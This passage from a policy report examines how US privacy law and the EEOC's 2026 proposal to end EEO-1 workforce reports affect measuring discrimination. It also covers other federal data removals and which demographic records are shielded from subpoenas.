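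The laws sometimes led to worse data collection instead of none. In 2011, the Department of Agriculture prohibited staff from guessing people's race by looking at them, for example when entering loan data. But its software still required an entry for race in 2019, and as late as 2022 the department had staff judge race by sight when it had no other record. Linking existing records was also hard. In a 2018 survey of 79 respondents at federal agencies, 47 said that statutes against sharing data were an obstacle, and 66 said the same of other regulations and policies.

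Gupta and colleagues want the Privacy Act to let a unit separate from the one running a program link records for bias assessments. The Treasury's tax analysts, for instance, could receive census data that the IRS's audit teams could not. Researchers who studied tax audits would then not have had to estimate race for 148 million returns. The change would also put actual race data alongside tax records in the same department, with only an internal boundary keeping it from the auditors. The Privacy Act's restrictions make discrimination harder to measure, but they also obstruct anyone compiling a list for a harmful purpose.

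### The proposal to end EEO-1 reports

Private employers have filed the EEO-1 report since 1966. It counts workers in ten job categories by sex and seven racial and ethnic groups. Employers with at least 100 workers must file it, and the data typically cover 73,000 employers and more than 50 million workers, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The EEOC may release only combined figures, not an individual company's form.

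On July 21, 2026, the agency's Republican majority voted to propose ending this report and five similar ones for unions, local governments, schools and others. The proposal makes four main arguments (Federal Register, 2026).

**The reports may encourage discrimination.** An employer may hire or fire by race to correct an imbalance, or see no imbalance and wrongly conclude that it has nothing to fix. The majority cites a 2024 ruling that a reasonable jury could find that Novant Health fired a White male executive because of his race or sex during a drive to diversify its leadership. But the proposal doesn't connect the firing to an EEO-1 report. The agency also had a milder remedy. In 2025 its chair, Andrea Lucas, warned employers not to use their reported data to discriminate, as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes.

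The categories are arbitrary. In the 1970s the agency counted people from the Indian subcontinent as White on some of its forms. The present categories can't show whether an employer favors Koreans over Indians, because both count as Asian. An employer can also assign a race to an employee who declines to give one.

**The reports may be unconstitutional.** Courts apply their strictest test when a government classifies people by race. The majority argues that collecting data from every large employer, without accusing any of them of wrongdoing, fails this test. A federal court rejected a similar challenge to the census in 2000, distinguishing between collecting racial data and using race to treat people differently. The majority replies that its categories go beyond collection because they help to choose "winners and losers". It limits this view to its own reports, which avoids a conflict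 with the Education Department. The department was meanwhile demanding far more detailed racial counts from more than 2,000 colleges, also without accusing them of anything.

The proposal says the reports cost too much, at $273 million a year for private employers and $3.9 million for the agency. But its own figures for employers, 5.24 million hours of work at a wage of $34.87, come to $183 million. The agency's press release (EEOC, 2026) says more than two million employers have to file. The proposal estimates that 110,000 employers file about 2.2 million reports, because companies with several workplaces file one for each.

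Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the proposal. She said the data help the agency see whether one complaint is part of a wider pattern. Her example was Vallarta, a California supermarket chain that the EEOC accuses of refusing to hire people who aren't Hispanic. Vallarta's reports showed an almost entirely Hispanic workforce. The example also weakens the majority's claim that the reports direct attention only to discrimination against minorities.

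A group of former Democratic commissioners and legal counselors called the idea that companies routinely use the data for quotas "unsupported speculation". Greene reports that Deborah Vagins of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights said unmeasured discrimination doesn't go away but becomes harder to prove. StateScoop's *States push back on EEOC plan to end workforce demographic reporting* (2026) reports that eight state and local civil rights agencies also objected, telling the EEOC that they might have to ask employers for the data directly when investigating complaints, which could create a patchwork of requirements.

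Comments on the proposed rule closed on August 24. Becker, in *Does Your Employer Discriminate?*, reported on September 10 that the EEOC could finalize it by the end of that month and that few people expected substantial changes. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, says federal contractors must keep filing until a final rule appears. But the reports had already stopped, because the EEOC did not open the 2026 collection in May as usual. Chai Feldblum, a former Democratic commissioner, expects a gap of several years before a new administration restarts the collection.

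Colorado has prepared for that gap by requiring certain private employers with at least 100 workers to send the same data to the state from July 2027, even if the federal report no longer exists, according to the law firm Littler. Employers must use the format that was in place on March 1, 2026. Massachusetts asks for a copy of the federal report, so it may have nothing new to collect if that report ends.

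### Other data the government has removed

Since January 2025, federal agencies have removed nearly all questions about gender identity from their future surveys and forms and have repeatedly postponed new standards for recording race. Every census since 1790 has asked about race. A draft Commerce Department rule would drop race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026).

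Dropping the question would make many other statistics less useful. In 2023 about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 White Americans died of heart disease, but researchers need a count of each population to find that the death rate was 21% higher for Black Americans. BISG would also become less accurate, because auditors would have to rely on smaller surveys or on tables from 2020, and the errors would grow as people moved. Someone with a language model could still guess many people's race from their names.

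In October 2026, dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* listed 375 removed datasets, questions and tools, including 38 whole datasets. The list includes a survey of mink farms and a report on petroleum storage, so the total doesn't measure the loss of data on race or sex. Some of the lost material is analysis rather than raw data. For example, the EEOC took down a 2024 report that had found almost no progress for women in technology jobs between 2014 and 2022.

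### Does ending the reports protect anyone?

The EEOC's proposal to end the EEO-1 report would not delete the demographic labels that employers already hold under people's names, which the report only summarizes. People worried about surveillance might welcome the proposal because data that isn't collected can't be misused, a reason the EEOC doesn't give. But that reasoning applies only to information that exists nowhere else, such as an applicant's religion.

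Ending the reports could still reduce the risk in two ways. First, a federal agency would no longer receive the forms, some of which contain very small counts. A branch with 30 workers leaves at least 110 of its 140 boxes empty, and a box containing one person may show how that person described their ethnicity. Second, employers would lose one reason to assign a race to workers who would rather not state one. The Uniform Guidelines separately require records of race and sex, but the administration wants to rescind those too. If both requirements end, some employers might stop recording race, which would leave less data to subpoena later.

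The opposing view is that the proposal gives up harmless totals but leaves the dangerous records in place. The proposal's text largely supports this. Employers would still have to keep any personnel records they make, including application forms, for at least a year. After someone files a discrimination charge, they would have to keep all relevant records until the case ends. The EEOC would also keep its power to demand these records, which it used against Nike and the University of Pennsylvania. The majority calls such demands "narrowly tailored", which describes how well they fit an accusation, but a request for names and home addresses is far more intrusive for the people in the records than a count of clerks.

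The totals in these reports prove less than their defenders sometimes claim. Suppose the employer with 750 applicants hires the 130 people its model selected. Its next report will show that 30 of these workers, or 23%, belong to group B. It won't show that group B made up 33% of the applicants, so nobody can calculate the ratio of 0.6 from it. It also won't show whether software made the decisions. The reports are useful for finding extremes, such as a supermarket chain with almost no workers from outside one group, and trends, such as the rise in women's share of senior jobs from 29.2% to 34.5% over the ten years to 2023.

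The proposal therefore does little for privacy unless employers also stop keeping demographic labels, and it may harm privacy if agencies demand more individual records instead. Meanwhile, of the S&P 100, the largest listed US companies, 24 stopped publishing their EEO-1 forms in 2025, although 60 still did.

### Which records a subpoena can't reach

US law protects some demographic records from compelled disclosure, but an employer's audit file isn't among them.

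| Records | What the law prevents | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| An employer's audit labels | Nothing specific, though a court can refuse an irrelevant or too burdensome demand | The whole file |
| EEO-1 reports at the EEOC | Staff making one company's form public before a legal proceeding | Sharing within government, and the employer's own records |
| Federal agencies' files on individuals | Disclosure without consent, with a dozen or so exceptions | Written requests from law enforcement agencies, "routine uses" and court orders |
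| A lender's self-test results | Use by regulators or borrowers in credit discrimination cases, if the lender is correcting any likely violation | Demands for other purposes, and the loan files |
| Census answers | Any use against the person, and any disclosure outside the bureau in identifiable form, even to a court | Published tables |

The self-test privilege is the closest thing to a law written for bias audits. It protects a lender that tests itself for discrimination, provided the lender fixes any problems it finds. But it covers only tests that produce new information, such as a survey of customers. Running BISG on existing loan files doesn't count, so the method lenders mostly use isn't privileged. The privilege also doesn't address the surveillance risk, because it shields the lender from accusations of credit discrimination but doesn't stop an immigration agency from asking for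 the same customers' national origin.

Census law provides much stronger protection, which extends to the copies that companies keep. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could demand a paper company's own copies of forms it had sent to the Census Bureau, because the law protected only the bureau's copies. Congress responded in 1962 by making companies' copies "immune from legal process", so no court can order a company to produce them. Census employees who disclose answers can go to prison for up to five years, compared with one year for EEOC staff who break the Title VII confidentiality rule.

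Congress could give audit labels the same immunity. An investigator could still obtain ordinary personnel records, but not the answers that people gave only for the audit. But a rejected applicant could not use those answers to prove discrimination either, and an employer might try to hide damaging evidence by calling it an audit. Congress could partly address this by borrowing a condition from the self-test privilege and ending the immunity if the employer does nothing about a disparity. That would expose people's labels because of their employer's failure, however, so it would be better to release only the selection rates.

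One federal law already gives some outside auditors immunity from court orders to disclose their data. Researchers who collect identifiable, sensitive information can obtain a certificate of confidentiality from the federal health department, and courts then can't make them hand over participants' names or answers without consent. Federally funded health studies often get one automatically, and others can apply. A university team studying bias in hiring software might qualify, but a company's routine compliance test probably would not. Congress could also repeal the protection after people had answered, as it did with census confidentiality in 1942.
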